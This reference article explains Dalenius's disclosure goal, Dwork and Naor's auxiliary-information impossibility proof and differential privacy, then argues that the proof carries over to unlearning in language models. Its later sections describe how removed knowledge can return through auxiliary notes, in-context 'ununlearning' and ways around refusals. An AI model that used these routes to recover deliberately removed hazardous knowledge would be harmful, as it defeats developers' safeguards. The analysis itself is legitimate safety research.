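# Auxiliary information, Dalenius's impossibility result and the removal of knowledge from AI models

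## Dalenius's goal, auxiliary information and knowledge removal in language models

Dalenius's goal is a standard of privacy for statistical databases, the records that census bureaus and health agencies use to publish counts and averages. A database meets the goal if no one with access to it can learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without access. Tore Dalenius (1917–2002), a statistician at Sweden's national statistics office, set out the underlying idea in 1977. Computer scientists later proved that no useful database can meet the standard, because people already have other information, some of which may combine with an otherwise harmless answer to reveal something about a person. The same difficulty may affect newer claims by AI developers that a model lacks some dangerous or private piece of knowledge.

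### The goal and its counterpart in cryptography

In the 1970s American federal agencies had no agreed definition of disclosure, although many of them had a legal duty to prevent it. Dalenius developed one while consulting for the government, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprints it almost word for word. Under this definition, a disclosure takes place if the release of survey statistics makes it possible to determine a characteristic of a person, such as income or the presence of an illness, more accurately than anyone could without the release. The survey need not have asked about the characteristic or covered the person. Dalenius gave the example of a population of all Swedish citizens and a survey that covers only those living in Sweden. His definition also protects Swedish citizens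 living abroad. His framework has a separate category, "extra-objective data", for any information that the survey was not designed to supply.

A definition this wide covers nearly every useful publication. An average wage, for example, slightly narrows the range of plausible wages for each worker it covers. The committee adopted the definition but did not require zero disclosure, because that would have ended a large proportion of the releases agencies were then making. It also faced a legal difficulty, because Congress had written the prohibitions in absolute terms. Title 13, the census statute, bars any publication from which someone could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. The committee concluded that a literal reading of such laws would stop or drastically cut the flow of federal statistics, and that the public really expected agencies to keep the probability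 of disclosure very low.

Dalenius seems to have thought the same. *Data Swapping* (Fienberg and McIntyre, 2005), a review of a protection method he helped to invent, describes his idea of disclosure as probabilistic and cites his later view that essentially no release of information is free of some possibility of disclosure. The name "Dalenius's goal" is therefore slightly unfair, since he defined what a perfect release would avoid and other people asked whether one was possible.

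Those people came from cryptography, where a guarantee of nearly the same form does hold. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced it in 1982 as semantic security. Encryption turns a message, the plaintext, into a scrambled version, the ciphertext. A scheme is semantically secure if anything an eavesdropper can feasibly work out about the plaintext from the ciphertext, she could have worked out without the ciphertext, knowing at most the message's length. Dalenius's goal is the same condition with the database in place of the ciphertext and a person's private facts in place of the plaintext.

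Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, recall that the work began in the summer of 2002 with the Census Bureau in mind, and that the researchers had not heard of Dalenius's paper. Using semantic security as their model, they tried to prove that access to a statistical database does not help an adversary compromise a person's privacy, where an adversary is anyone who tries to learn what the database should protect. They could not prove this for an adversary with arbitrary outside information. Dwork (2006) explained why in *Differential Privacy*, which announced that a formal version of the goal, modelled on semantic security, is impossible to achieve. Dwork and Naor (2010) gave the proof at length in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*.

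### Auxiliary information

Auxiliary information is whatever an adversary knows or can obtain other than through the database in question, for example from newspapers, medical studies, labour statistics or gossip. Dwork and Naor explain its effect with a parable. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio interviewer, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Someone who knows only this learns little about her height, but an adversary who also has access to the database can look up the Lithuanian average and subtract two inches to get her exact height. If the average is 5 feet 6 inches, she is 5 feet 4 inches.

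In the parable, Dwork and Smith explicitly assume that there is no other feasible way to learn the average, perhaps because a new study would cost too much. If an almanac printed the average height of Lithuanian women, the adversary would not need the database, and access to it would add nothing.

Terry Gross's height can be disclosed even if she is not in the database, so there may be no record of hers for the curator to delete. Adding noise to the answers would not help much, since an approximate average still gives her approximate height, and the impossibility proof covers databases that return noisy answers. The disclosure depends on the average height of Lithuanian women, which is the kind of general fact the database exists to supply.

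In other cases the person is in the data. The blog post *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015) gives an example about a charity. An official praises a donor by mentioning that he gave twice as much as the average donor. The charity later publishes its total receipts and number of donors, as charities often do, and anyone who heard the remark can calculate exactly how much he gave. The outside fact can also be impersonal. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gave the example of a table showing that 36 people in one state receive an average monthly benefit of $190. A reader who learns that $190 is the most the programme pays anyone can infer that all 36 receive exactly that amount.

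The adversary in the parable is artificial, and Dwork and Naor grant that theirs is "arguably contrived". They show that for any useful database some damaging piece of auxiliary information exists, but leave open how likely anyone is to hold it. Their result refutes a promise about every possible adversary, but doesn't measure the danger in practice. As a practical threat, Dwork and Smith point to linkage attacks, in which someone matches a released data set against outside records to identify the people in it. Researchers had done this to health-insurance records and to the film ratings that Netflix published for a prize competition.

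Encryption avoids the problem because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not, so a message can inform the recipient without informing the eavesdropper. With a statistical database, the analyst and the adversary see the same answers and may be the same person. A database that returned only blank output would protect everybody, but once its output gives users new information, an outside fact can link that information to a secret. Dwork and Naor prove this formally. Differential privacy, the standard that Dwork and others proposed instead, gives a weaker guarantee, roughly that any output is almost equally likely whether or not one person's data is included.

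### Unlearning and the filtering of training data

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions fit. They don't enter facts one at a time, and what the model can tell a user about chemistry, or about a private person, depends on the weights taken together. Developers have no reliable way to find and erase the particular numbers that hold a given fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where deleting an entry is simple.

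Unlearning is the attempt to get a similar result by changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data, or no longer holds chosen knowledge. The chosen data or facts are called the forget set. Interest in unlearning grew from about 2016 with the European Union's data protection regulation, whose Article 17 lets people demand, with exceptions, that a company erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often interpret the article as covering models trained on the data, though this is still disputed. Destroying a whole model because one person out of many thousands asked for erasure would be extreme. The straightforward remedy is to train a new model, called the reference model, from scratch on everything except the forget set. Retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, and many treat the reference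 model as the "gold standard" for judging them.

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has since come to cover both removal, which ends the influence of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes a model less likely to produce certain outputs through further training or a filter on its answers. Most unlearning methods for models that generate text or images use suppression, which takes much less computation, but the information may remain in the weights and may surface under unusual prompting.

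Developers can also act before training by leaving documents on the unwanted subject out of the training data, a practice known as data filtering. The first model they build is then in effect the reference model, and it has nothing to unlearn. However, filtering removes documents, and some knowledge is not contained in any single document. A developer can drop a specific paper on designing novel viruses, but a model may assemble a general understanding of how to synthesise a toxic molecule from many texts that are each harmless. Even a single fact may survive filtering. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any mention of a certain telephone number may still generate that number, because it has seen many others. A wider filter would also remove knowledge that developers want to keep. To make sure that an image model could never draw Spiderman, they might have to remove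 comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue.

Personal data was the first reason for this work, and safety has become another. A model trained on most of the public scientific literature might help a user make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer system. Developers can train the model to refuse such requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a persistent user may find a way around the refusals. The risk is greater when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the knowledge were fully removed, these users could not recover it from the model.

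A regulator needs somebody to be able to show this. A common test compares a model's scores before and after treatment on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber-security hazards. A low score afterwards is evidence about how the model answers those questions in that format, but much weaker evidence about how it would respond to a user who asks differently or already has half of the answer. This gap matters when a regulator must decide whether a developer may publish the weights, because that decision cannot be reversed later. Demanding proof that the model does not contain the knowledge at all would be a natural response, but such absolute wording would resemble the census statute's, which the agencies of the 1970s found they could not apply as written.

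### Two things "the model does not know X" can mean

The removed item, X, is a fact, procedure or answer that a model is supposed to lack. A developer who says the model does not know X may be making either of two claims.

The weaker claim, absence from the weights, is that the model's parameters alone carry no information about the removed item, X. Someone who read every parameter perfectly, with nothing else to go on, would be no better able to guess X than before. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and X is zero. This is usually what people mean when they say that knowledge has been deleted. Filtering the training data does not guarantee it, because a model can reconstruct some things from the data that remain, as in the telephone number example.

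The stronger claim, no gain from access, is that no adversary, whatever auxiliary information it holds, learns more about the removed item with the model than without it. This is Dalenius's goal with a model in place of the database and X in place of the person's private fact. It implies the first claim, at least where access includes reading the weights, because it also covers adversaries with no auxiliary information. The first claim does not imply the stronger one.

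Suppose a developer trains a model on data that never mentions a certain hazardous procedure. An adversary finds a note saying that the procedure must be run ten degrees below the boiling point of a particular solvent. The model supplies the boiling point, because ordinary chemistry is part of its permitted knowledge, meaning everything it is still supposed to know and tell its users. The adversary subtracts ten and has the right temperature, although nothing in the model's weights concerned the procedure. If the adversary could have found the boiling point in a chemistry handbook, the model added nothing. The example therefore assumes, like the one about the Lithuanian average, that the adversary could not get the number elsewhere. The argument depends partly on how often that assumption holds for language models, whose training text is mostly public.

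Bogen and colleagues describe a case closer to Terry Gross's. A developer retrains a model without one individual's records but keeps the records of people similar to her. A user then gives the model some facts about her, perhaps public ones such as her address and age, and asks about her health. The model combines those facts with patterns learned from the other people's records and produces a sensitive conclusion about her, although her own records were not in its training data. The case is hypothetical, and the accuracy of such a conclusion would have to be tested. The case also casts some doubt on the weaker claim, since patterns in other people's records may already reveal a little about her, much as an average wage does about each worker.

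Dwork and Naor proved their theorem about databases. If it carries over to language models, the first question is whether it rules out the claim that the knowledge is absent from the weights or the claim that access to the model gives no gain. The second is what a developer could truthfully promise, and a regulator could check, in place of the claim it rules out.

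## Why no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal

The height parable works because the database supplies a number that the adversary lacks, and somebody has already stated a secret in terms of that number. Dwork and Naor prove that the same thing can happen with any useful database. If users can learn something from it that they could not have predicted, then a person who knows the data can write a note that is useless by itself but reveals a secret to anyone who also has the database's answers.

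### The parties in the proof

The proof starts with a database, DB, drawn at random from a probability distribution D. The distribution captures everything that anyone knows about the database beforehand, for instance that it covers only people who own at least two pets. The curator releases information from the database through a privacy mechanism, San, which may publish a single table or answer questions one at a time, and may add random noise.

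Dwork and Naor exclude mechanisms that release only blank output by defining usefulness through a utility vector, w, which is a list of κ binary answers to questions about the data. Users should be able to learn all or most of w from the mechanism but should not be able to predict it from D. The questions can be about anything, and w can include a number, such as an average height, as a string of binary digits.

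The definition of a privacy breach is just as general. A procedure C takes the distribution D, the database and a string of bits, and decides whether producing that string counts as a breach. The string might encode a person's income or diagnosis. Dwork and Naor require that a breach be hard to produce from D alone, since otherwise there is no privacy to lose. They also require that someone with the whole database be able to find a breach, since otherwise the curator could safely publish the raw data. They write y for the breach and ℓ for its length in bits.

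The auxiliary information generator, X, takes D and the database as inputs and outputs a string z, the auxiliary information. The adversary, A, receives z and uses the mechanism. The simulator, A\*, receives the same z but has no access of any kind to the database. Both know D, and each wins by producing a breach. The simulator represents Dalenius's person "without access", so the difference between their success rates measures what access to the database adds.

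Under the theorem, for any mechanism and any definition of a breach, there exist a generator and an adversary such that, for every distribution D that meets certain conditions and every possible simulator,

Pr[A wins, given z and San] − Pr[A\* wins, given z] ≥ Δ.

Dalenius's goal requires this difference, Δ, to be close to zero for every z, but Dwork and Naor show that it can be close to 1.

### Hiding a secret behind the answers

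In the simplest case, users learn all of w, as when a health agency publishes an exact table of how many people in each ten-year age group have each illness.

The generator has the database as its input, so it can compute w and find a breach y. It must then encode y so that only someone who has w can read it. The standard tool for this is the one-time pad, a string of random bits, r, as long as the message. The sender combines the message and the pad with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If y is 1011 and r is 0110, the coded message is 1101. XORing 1101 with r gives back 1011. Someone without r learns nothing about y from 1101, because each of the sixteen possible four-bit secrets would give 1101 under some pad, and all the pads are equally likely.

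The pad has to come from w, because the adversary will learn w and the simulator won't. However, the answers in w are not uniformly random, since some are more likely than others and many are related to one another. The proof therefore needs a measure of how unpredictable w is and a way to turn an unpredictable string into a nearly uniform one.

Min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. An adversary's best strategy is to guess the likeliest value, as *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) explains, so a value is more secure when that guess is less likely to succeed. If the likeliest value has probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin has one bit of min-entropy, and a coin that lands heads three times out of four has about 0.4. Even a long list can have very little. If w is a list of a thousand answers and one particular list has probability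 one half, w has one bit of min-entropy, however varied the other possible lists are.

The conversion uses a strong randomness extractor, a function Ext that takes w and a random seed s and outputs a shorter string that is nearly uniform, even to someone who knows the seed. In one simple kind of extractor, the seed picks a random selection of the answers in w for each output bit, and the bit is 1 if the number of yeses in that selection is odd. Someone who knows which answers were selected, but not what they are, can hardly do better than chance at guessing whether that number is odd or even. Extraction loses some min-entropy, but it is enough for w to have about ℓ + 2log₂(1/η) bits of min-entropy to produce ℓ bits that differ from uniform by at most η. Replacing truly random bits with the extracted ones then changes the probability of any event by at most η.

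The generator then works as follows.

1. Find a breach y of length ℓ in the database.
2. Compute the utility vector w.
3. Choose a random seed s and compute the pad r = Ext(w, s), which is also ℓ bits long.
4. Output z = (s, y ⊕ r).

The adversary learns w from the mechanism, takes s from z, computes the same pad r and applies XOR to recover y. It wins whenever the database contains a breach of that length.

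The simulator has s and y ⊕ r but not w. Since r is nearly uniform, y ⊕ r is also nearly uniform, whatever y is. The simulator could have generated such a string itself at random, so z barely raises its chance of winning above what it would have been from D alone.

This argument has a gap, because y and w come from the same database. If the secret were closely related to the published answers, fixing y might make w much easier to predict, and the pad would no longer be uniform. Dwork's 2006 version of the proof assumes that w stays unpredictable given any breach. Dwork and Naor instead derive this from a condition on w alone, that its min-entropy is at least 3ℓ + 2log₂(1/η).

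The proof is by contradiction. A secret y is troublesome if knowing it leaves w with fewer than ℓ + 2log₂(1/η) bits of min-entropy. Suppose that troublesome secrets had a total probability above 2^−ℓ. Then someone with no access at all could guess w by picking a y at random and naming the likeliest w given that y. The database has a troublesome secret with probability above 2^−ℓ, the random y matches it with probability 2^−ℓ, and the guess at w succeeds with probability above 2^−(ℓ + 2log₂(1/η)). Multiplying the three gives a better chance of guessing w than its min-entropy allows. So the troublesome secrets have a total probability of at most 2^−ℓ, which the proof counts as one more small error.

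### The size of the gap

Adding up the ways in which the attack can fail, or the simulator can get lucky, gives

Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ).

The table defines each term and gives its value for a worked example with a 20-bit secret, which is long enough to encode almost any six-digit number.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Chance that the database contains no breach of length ℓ | 0.01 |
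| μ | Best chance of producing a breach from the mechanism with no auxiliary information | 0.001 |
| η | Error of the extractor | 2^−20, about 0.000001 |
| 2^−ℓ | Chance of a secret that makes w too predictable | 2^−20, about 0.000001 |

In total, w needs 3 × 20 = 60 bits of min-entropy plus 2 × 20 = 40 bits for the extractor, or 100 bits. The adversary then produces the secret at least 99 per cent of the time, while the simulator, which holds the same note, produces it at most about 0.1 per cent of the time, a gap of about 0.989.

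A hundred bits of min-entropy is a modest requirement for a statistical agency. A hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions with even odds would meet it, as would a larger number of questions whose answers are lopsided or related. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from γ and μ, which depend on the database and the mechanism. The construction itself adds only about two parts in a million. A longer pad or a better extractor would reduce that further but would require more min-entropy.

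The term μ also involves an assumption in the curator's favour, that the mechanism protects privacy against people who have no outside information. The theorem therefore covers well-designed mechanisms too. The theorem is less informative about very short secrets. For a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether somebody has a certain illness, a coin toss is right about half the time, so the formula gives no positive gap. The attack still works, however, and takes an adversary from even odds to certainty.

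### Noisy answers

The attack can still work if the curator adds noise to the answers, which prevents the generator from knowing exactly which answers the adversary will see. Noise would defeat an attack that used an ordinary extractor, because one changed answer in w can produce a completely different pad. Dwork and Naor instead use a fuzzy extractor, a tool that Dodis and colleagues developed for fingerprints and iris scans. Two scans of the same finger rarely match exactly, so a system that derives a key from a fingerprint has to derive the same key from a slightly different scan.

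A fuzzy extractor has two procedures. The first takes a string and outputs a pad r and a public helper string p. The second takes p and any string close enough to the original, and returns the same r. The pad remains nearly uniform to someone who has only p.

A small example shows how both can hold. Suppose that three unpredictable answers are 010. The generator picks a random bit, say 1, writes it three times as 111, and publishes the XOR of 010 and 111, which is 101, as the helper. A user whose noisy copy of the answers is 011 XORs it with 101 and gets 110. Two of the three digits are 1, so the user correctly concludes that the bit is 1. Someone who has only the helper can tell that the answers were either 010, which would make the bit 1, or 101, which would make it 0, but cannot tell which. Practical versions use more efficient error-correcting codes and much longer strings.

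In the general proof, the mechanism always reveals a version of w with errors in at most κ/c of its κ positions, where c is a constant. The generator runs the mechanism itself to get one noisy copy, feeds that copy to the fuzzy extractor, and outputs z = (p, y ⊕ r). The adversary gets a different noisy copy from the mechanism. Each copy has at most κ/c errors, so the two copies differ in at most 2κ/c positions. If the fuzzy extractor tolerates that many differences, the adversary recovers r and uses it to compute y.

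The helper string p could undermine the proof, because it carries some information about the answers and might reveal a secret even to the simulator. However, the generator computes p only from an output of the mechanism, and by assumption nobody can produce a breach from such an output alone with a probability above μ. So p reveals no more than the curator was already willing to release. The formula for Δ stays the same, but the noisy answers must now have enough min-entropy to cover the length of p as well as 3ℓ bits. Noise can take a mechanism outside the theorem if it makes the answers too inaccurate for any fuzzy extractor to tolerate, but then the database no longer gives the accurate answers it was meant to provide.

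### Ways out of the theorem

Encryption meets a nearly identical standard, and Dwork explains why the attack does not work against it. The generator can prepare z because it can work out in advance what a user will learn from the database. With a good encryption scheme, knowing the message does not help predict the ciphertext the eavesdropper will see, even when the message is a single bit, so the generator has nothing from which to build a shared pad. A database has no key to keep adversaries out, so they can get the pad from the same answers that inform its users.

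Dwork and Naor point out that this attack can't be dismissed for needing too much computing power, as theoretical attacks in cryptography often are. The generator only has to run the mechanism and do what an ordinary user does, and the adversary does even less. The only step that could take a lot of computing is finding a secret in the full database, and someone who holds the records may only need to look up a diagnosis.

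An easier objection is that nobody would behave like the generator. Someone who knows the secret and wants to expose it could publish it directly, and would have no obvious reason to put it in a code that only a statistical table can unlock. Dwork and Naor grant that their adversary is contrived. They argue that no useful mechanism can prevent disclosure entirely, since "the obstacle is usefulness itself", but they don't think researchers should give up on limiting it.

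The height parable is a more natural version of the same construction. Terry Gross's height is y, the average height of Lithuanian women is w, and the two-inch difference between them is z. Subtraction replaces XOR. This hint reveals more than the one in the proof, since anyone who knows roughly how tall Lithuanian women are can use it to estimate her height. But people do make such remarks without intending to expose a secret.

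Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, question the proof's condition on min-entropy. They point out that it requires the published answers to be harder to guess than the secret, which is not true of much of what people want from a statistical database. The average of a large sample is close to the population average, so an analyst who knew how heights were distributed in the population could predict the sample average well. For that analyst, a suitably rounded average has almost no min-entropy, and the hint about Terry Gross would have revealed her height without the database. Saeidian and colleagues therefore don't consider publishing the average a breach of her privacy. In their view, a breach discloses facts that would be hard to guess even with full knowledge of the population, such as the contents of one person's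 record.

With these new definitions, they prove that a mechanism can be useful and still never completely disclose any fact whose min-entropy is above a chosen level, whatever auxiliary information the adversary has. They also obtain a counterpart of the impossibility result, in which a mechanism that discloses one fact always discloses another that is easier to guess.

This corrects the idea that Dwork and Naor ruled out every guarantee about what an adversary can learn, but it doesn't make Dalenius's goal achievable. The analyst who knows the true distribution is a convenient benchmark, but agencies carry out surveys because nobody knows that distribution. The database does reveal Terry Gross's height to an adversary with only a vague idea of Lithuanian heights, and Dalenius would have counted that as a disclosure. The new theorem also rules out only certainty for adversaries whose beliefs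 differ from the true distribution, so a mechanism could still leave them nearly sure of a secret.

Saeidian and colleagues also distinguish Dwork and Naor's result from a theorem that Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published in 2011. Under that theorem, a mechanism that protects privacy for every possible distribution of the data is practically useless. Dwork and Naor's result holds even if there is only one possible distribution and everybody knows it, because the difficulty comes entirely from what else the adversary knows.

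### From an absolute to a relative guarantee

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes Dalenius's own paper as calling the elimination of disclosure "not operationally feasible". The proof gave computer scientists a reason to look for a different kind of guarantee, and the parable suggested one. Nothing a curator did with Terry Gross's record could keep her height secret, but a curator can control how much that record affects the results.

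Dwork and the computer scientist Frank McSherry turned this into a definition. A randomised mechanism K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ by the presence of at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices, and the inequality must hold both when the record is added and when it is removed. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Dwork and Smith call the choice of ε a social question and mention values from 0.01 up to ln 3, which is about 1.1. At ε = 0.1, if an outcome has a 1 per cent chance without a person's data, it has at most about a 1.105 per cent chance with it.

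Dwork and Smith consider ε = ln 3, where a person's presence in the database can at most triple the probability of any answer. Suppose a user asks whether the person with a certain social security number searched three times last week for an embarrassing medical condition, and the mechanism returns a randomised answer that the user reads as yes or no. If the probability of a yes is less than 1/7 when the person is absent from the database, it is less than 3/7 when they are present, so the answer is still more likely to be no even if they made the searches. If the probability of a yes is already 1/2 when the person is absent, a yes is hardly evidence that they made the searches.

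Differential privacy limits the ratio between the two probabilities, which rules out some schemes that look safe on average. For example, a curator could publish the complete records of a few people chosen at random from a large database. Each person's risk would be very small, but somebody's data would always be fully exposed. Differential privacy forbids this because an output that exposes a person's record would have no chance of appearing if that record were absent.

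The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise, scaled to the largest change that one record could make to the answer. If a database holds the heights of at least 10,000 women, all between four and seven feet tall, adding or removing one woman can change the average by at most 0.0036 inches. With ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of 0.036 inches, so users still get the average to within a small fraction of an inch.

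Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever auxiliary information or computing power the adversary has, because it concerns the probabilities of the outputs themselves. An adversary can combine an output with any outside fact, but the same output was almost as likely to appear without the person's record. There is also some evidence that weaker definitions have little to offer. *Differential privacy from axioms* (Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, 2025) proves that any measure of privacy that meets four basic requirements is equivalent to differential privacy, up to polynomial factors in the amount of data needed. Two of the requirements are that the measure must not allow blatant violations of privacy and that its protection must hold up reasonably well when a curator releases several results from the same data.

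Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau now use differential privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for judging claims about it, partly because software sellers may promise more than the definition guarantees. For instance, they may claim that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database.

The definition does give Terry Gross some protection. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover her, the presence of her record will not significantly change her chances of being covered. She therefore has little to gain from refusing to take part or giving false answers. The guarantee is weaker, however, when several records contain the same information about her.

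Differential privacy does not promise that her height will stay secret. The noise in the example above is far too small to hide it, so an adversary who has the two-inch hint can still work it out almost exactly. Dwork and Naor's theorem applies to any mechanism that gives useful answers, including differentially private ones. If she was never in the database, the definition gives her no protection, because she has no record to add or remove.

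## The case that the impossibility extends to removed knowledge

Dwork and Naor's proof requires a mechanism that gives users answers they could not have predicted, and a secret that people with no outside information cannot learn from it. The mechanism does not have to be a database of records about people, or answer with counts and averages. A language model that has lost one piece of knowledge and is still useful for everything else seems to meet both requirements. If so, a developer cannot truthfully promise that access to the model will help nobody recover the removed knowledge, because somebody could hold auxiliary information that reveals it when combined with the model's answers.

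No published theorem appears to apply this result to unlearning, so the mapping below is this reference's own, and no referee has checked it. The other limits that researchers have proved concern how well a method that uses less computation than retraining can imitate the reference model. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) count a method as successful if no efficient adversary can tell its result from a retrained model. They show that a method that makes no random choices can succeed only by producing exactly the model that retraining would produce. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that methods with access to the trained model and the forget set, but not the rest of the training data, cannot in general both come close to retraining and leave a useful model, unless the original model has memorised enough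 of its data. Both works treat the reference model as the ideal, but Dwork and Naor's argument, if it carries over, applies to the reference model too.

### The terms of the proof applied to a model

For a model, the database in the proof becomes a body of facts that includes both the permitted knowledge and the removed item. The privacy mechanism becomes everything the developer does before a user gets an answer, including filtering the data, training and unlearning. Dwork and Naor's result covers both publishing a protected data set once, which resembles publishing a model's weights, and answering questions through an interface, which resembles offering a chatbot.

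| Symbol | For a database | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| San | The curator's privacy mechanism | The model after removal |
| w | Answers that users should be able to learn | Answers to permitted questions |
| y | The secret about a person | The removed item |
| z | Auxiliary information | A note by someone who knows the removed item and the permitted answers |
| A | A person with z and access to the database | A person with the note and the model |
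| A\* | A person with z and no access | A person with the same note and no model |
| μ | Best chance of producing y from the mechanism alone | Best chance of getting the removed item from the model alone |

Some of the proof's conditions are easy to meet. The removed item is presumably hard to guess, and somebody must know it to write the note. The term γ, which accounts for databases that contain no suitable secret, is zero because a developer who removes knowledge has already chosen the secret.

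The more demanding condition is that people without the model cannot predict the permitted answers. A 20-bit item, such as a six-digit number, needs permitted answers with 100 bits of min-entropy, as it does with a database. Longer items need more, and for a page of instructions that could be compressed to 3,000 bits, the proof would need about 9,000 bits. The note's author could manage with far less by turning the answers into a 128-bit key and encrypting the page with an ordinary cipher. With the same extractor, and answers unrelated to the page, 168 bits would be enough, although the note would then hide the page only from people who could not break the cipher. The answers may not be this unpredictable to people without the model, since models learn largely from public text.

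Chatbots often word the same answer differently, much as a privacy mechanism may add different noise each time. The fuzzy extractor in Dwork and Naor's general proof handles these differences as long as the answers don't vary too much. A user who has downloaded the weights can avoid most of the variation by always choosing the model's most likely next word.

In one respect the attack is easier against a model. The generator in the proof has to work out from the database what users will learn, whereas someone writing a note about a released model can ask it a few hundred permitted questions and build the pad from the replies. The replies don't have to be correct, because the pad only has to be unpredictable to people without the model. But the same attack works with any long document that the note's reader has and other people lack, such as an unpublished diary. The model then serves only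 as a key and gives the reader no information about the subject of the removed item. A standard that allows no gain from access may therefore be stricter than anybody needs.

### When removal succeeds

Dwork and Naor assume that someone who has only the mechanism almost never learns the secret. For an AI model, this means that removal succeeded, so a user who has only the model almost never gets the removed item, however they question it.

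When γ is zero and the removed item is reasonably long, the theorem guarantees a gap of about 1 − μ between the person with the model and the person without it. For example, if the item is 20 bits long and a determined user can still extract it from a treated model four times in ten, μ is 0.4 and the guaranteed gap is only about 0.6. If a better method reduces μ to 0.001, the guaranteed gap rises to about 0.999.

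Better removal widens the guaranteed gap without making the model more dangerous, since a person with both the note and the model gets the item either way. The gap grows because the proof uses μ to limit what someone could learn from the note alone. If removal failed, users may get the item through unusual prompts or further training, and the developer's claim can be shown false without the theorem. The theorem therefore matters most when the developer has removed the item well.

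The impossibility also applies to a model that never saw the item. Suppose a developer filters the training data perfectly, so that μ falls to the chance of a good guess. The note still works, because its author uses only the permitted answers, which the filter leaves in place. Terry Gross was likewise exposed even when she was not in the database. Retraining from scratch does not help either, since the reference model has the same permitted knowledge. A regulator who required that access to a model give no gain would have to reject every useful model, so the standard could not distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

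### The argument in one bit

The smallest example uses two coins. Someone tosses them separately and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The result of one toss, Y, is the removed item, and the result of the other, W, is a permitted answer. The model holds only W. Someone who knows both results writes a note, Z, containing Y ⊕ W.

| Removed item Y | Permitted answer W | Note Z = Y ⊕ W |
|---|---|---|
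| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A user with the model but not the note might learn that W is 1. Two rows of the table have W = 1, one with Y = 0 and the other with Y = 1, so the user still has even odds of guessing Y. A reader with the note but not the model might learn that Z is 1, which also leaves even odds. Someone with both can find the only row that fits and knows Y for certain.

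Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Here I(Y; W) = 0, which is the formal condition for Y to be absent from the weights. The condition that access gives no gain is stronger. It requires that I(Y; W | Z), the amount that the model reveals about Y to someone who already has the note, be zero for every possible note. For this note it is 1 bit, which is all there is to know about Y.

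Real permitted answers are often easier to guess than a coin toss. Suppose everybody knows that W is 1 with probability 0.9. A reader with only the note should guess that Y is the opposite of Z, and will be right nine times out of ten. With the model as well, the reader can be certain of Y. In bits, the note alone reveals about 0.53 of the one bit in Y, and the model adds the remaining 0.47, which is exactly the entropy of W, a measure of how uncertain people were about the permitted answer.

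The model's contribution falls to zero only if the reader was already sure of W. The same calculation works for any yes-or-no question put to a model, even one unrelated to the secret. So access to a model gives people no gain only if they could have predicted all its answers without it, and such a model would be of no use to them.

### A bakery's oven temperature

The coins are artificial, but people write similar notes in ordinary life. Suppose a bakery keeps its oven temperature secret, and a former employee mentions to a friend that it is 15 degrees above the usual temperature for sourdough. The friend, who knows nothing about baking, asks a language model for the usual temperature, gets 230°C, and adds 15 to reach 245°C. The model gave ordinary kitchen advice, and the developer has nothing to unlearn because the bakery's recipe was never in the training data.

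This example is less exact than the coin example. Someone who knows the usual temperature can already guess that the bakery's is close to it, so the model alone gives a little information about the secret, just as the average height of Lithuanian women does about Terry Gross's height. Like the height example, this one assumes that the friend cannot easily find the usual temperature elsewhere, such as in a cookbook.

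The developer could try to prevent the disclosure by also removing the usual temperature for sourdough. That would mean removing many bread recipes, because a model that has seen them could estimate the temperature. Even then, the employee might have told the friend that the oven is 13 degrees above the melting point of tin, which is 232°C. The developer has to decide what to remove before releasing the model, and anyone can later write a note that refers to whatever is left.

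### Removed concepts rebuilt in the prompt

Researchers have made informal versions of this argument without using Dwork and Naor's theorem. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) starts from in-context learning, a language model's ability to take up new facts or tasks from a prompt while its weights stay the same. The paper uses the term "ununlearning" for what happens when a user supplies, in the prompt, knowledge that the model has lost or never had.

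Their example separates basic facts, which they call axioms, from the concepts built on them, which they call theorems. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and an animal that is big, striped and gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The developer must leave "big" and "striped" in the model, because removing them would damage its knowledge of zebras. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers as before.

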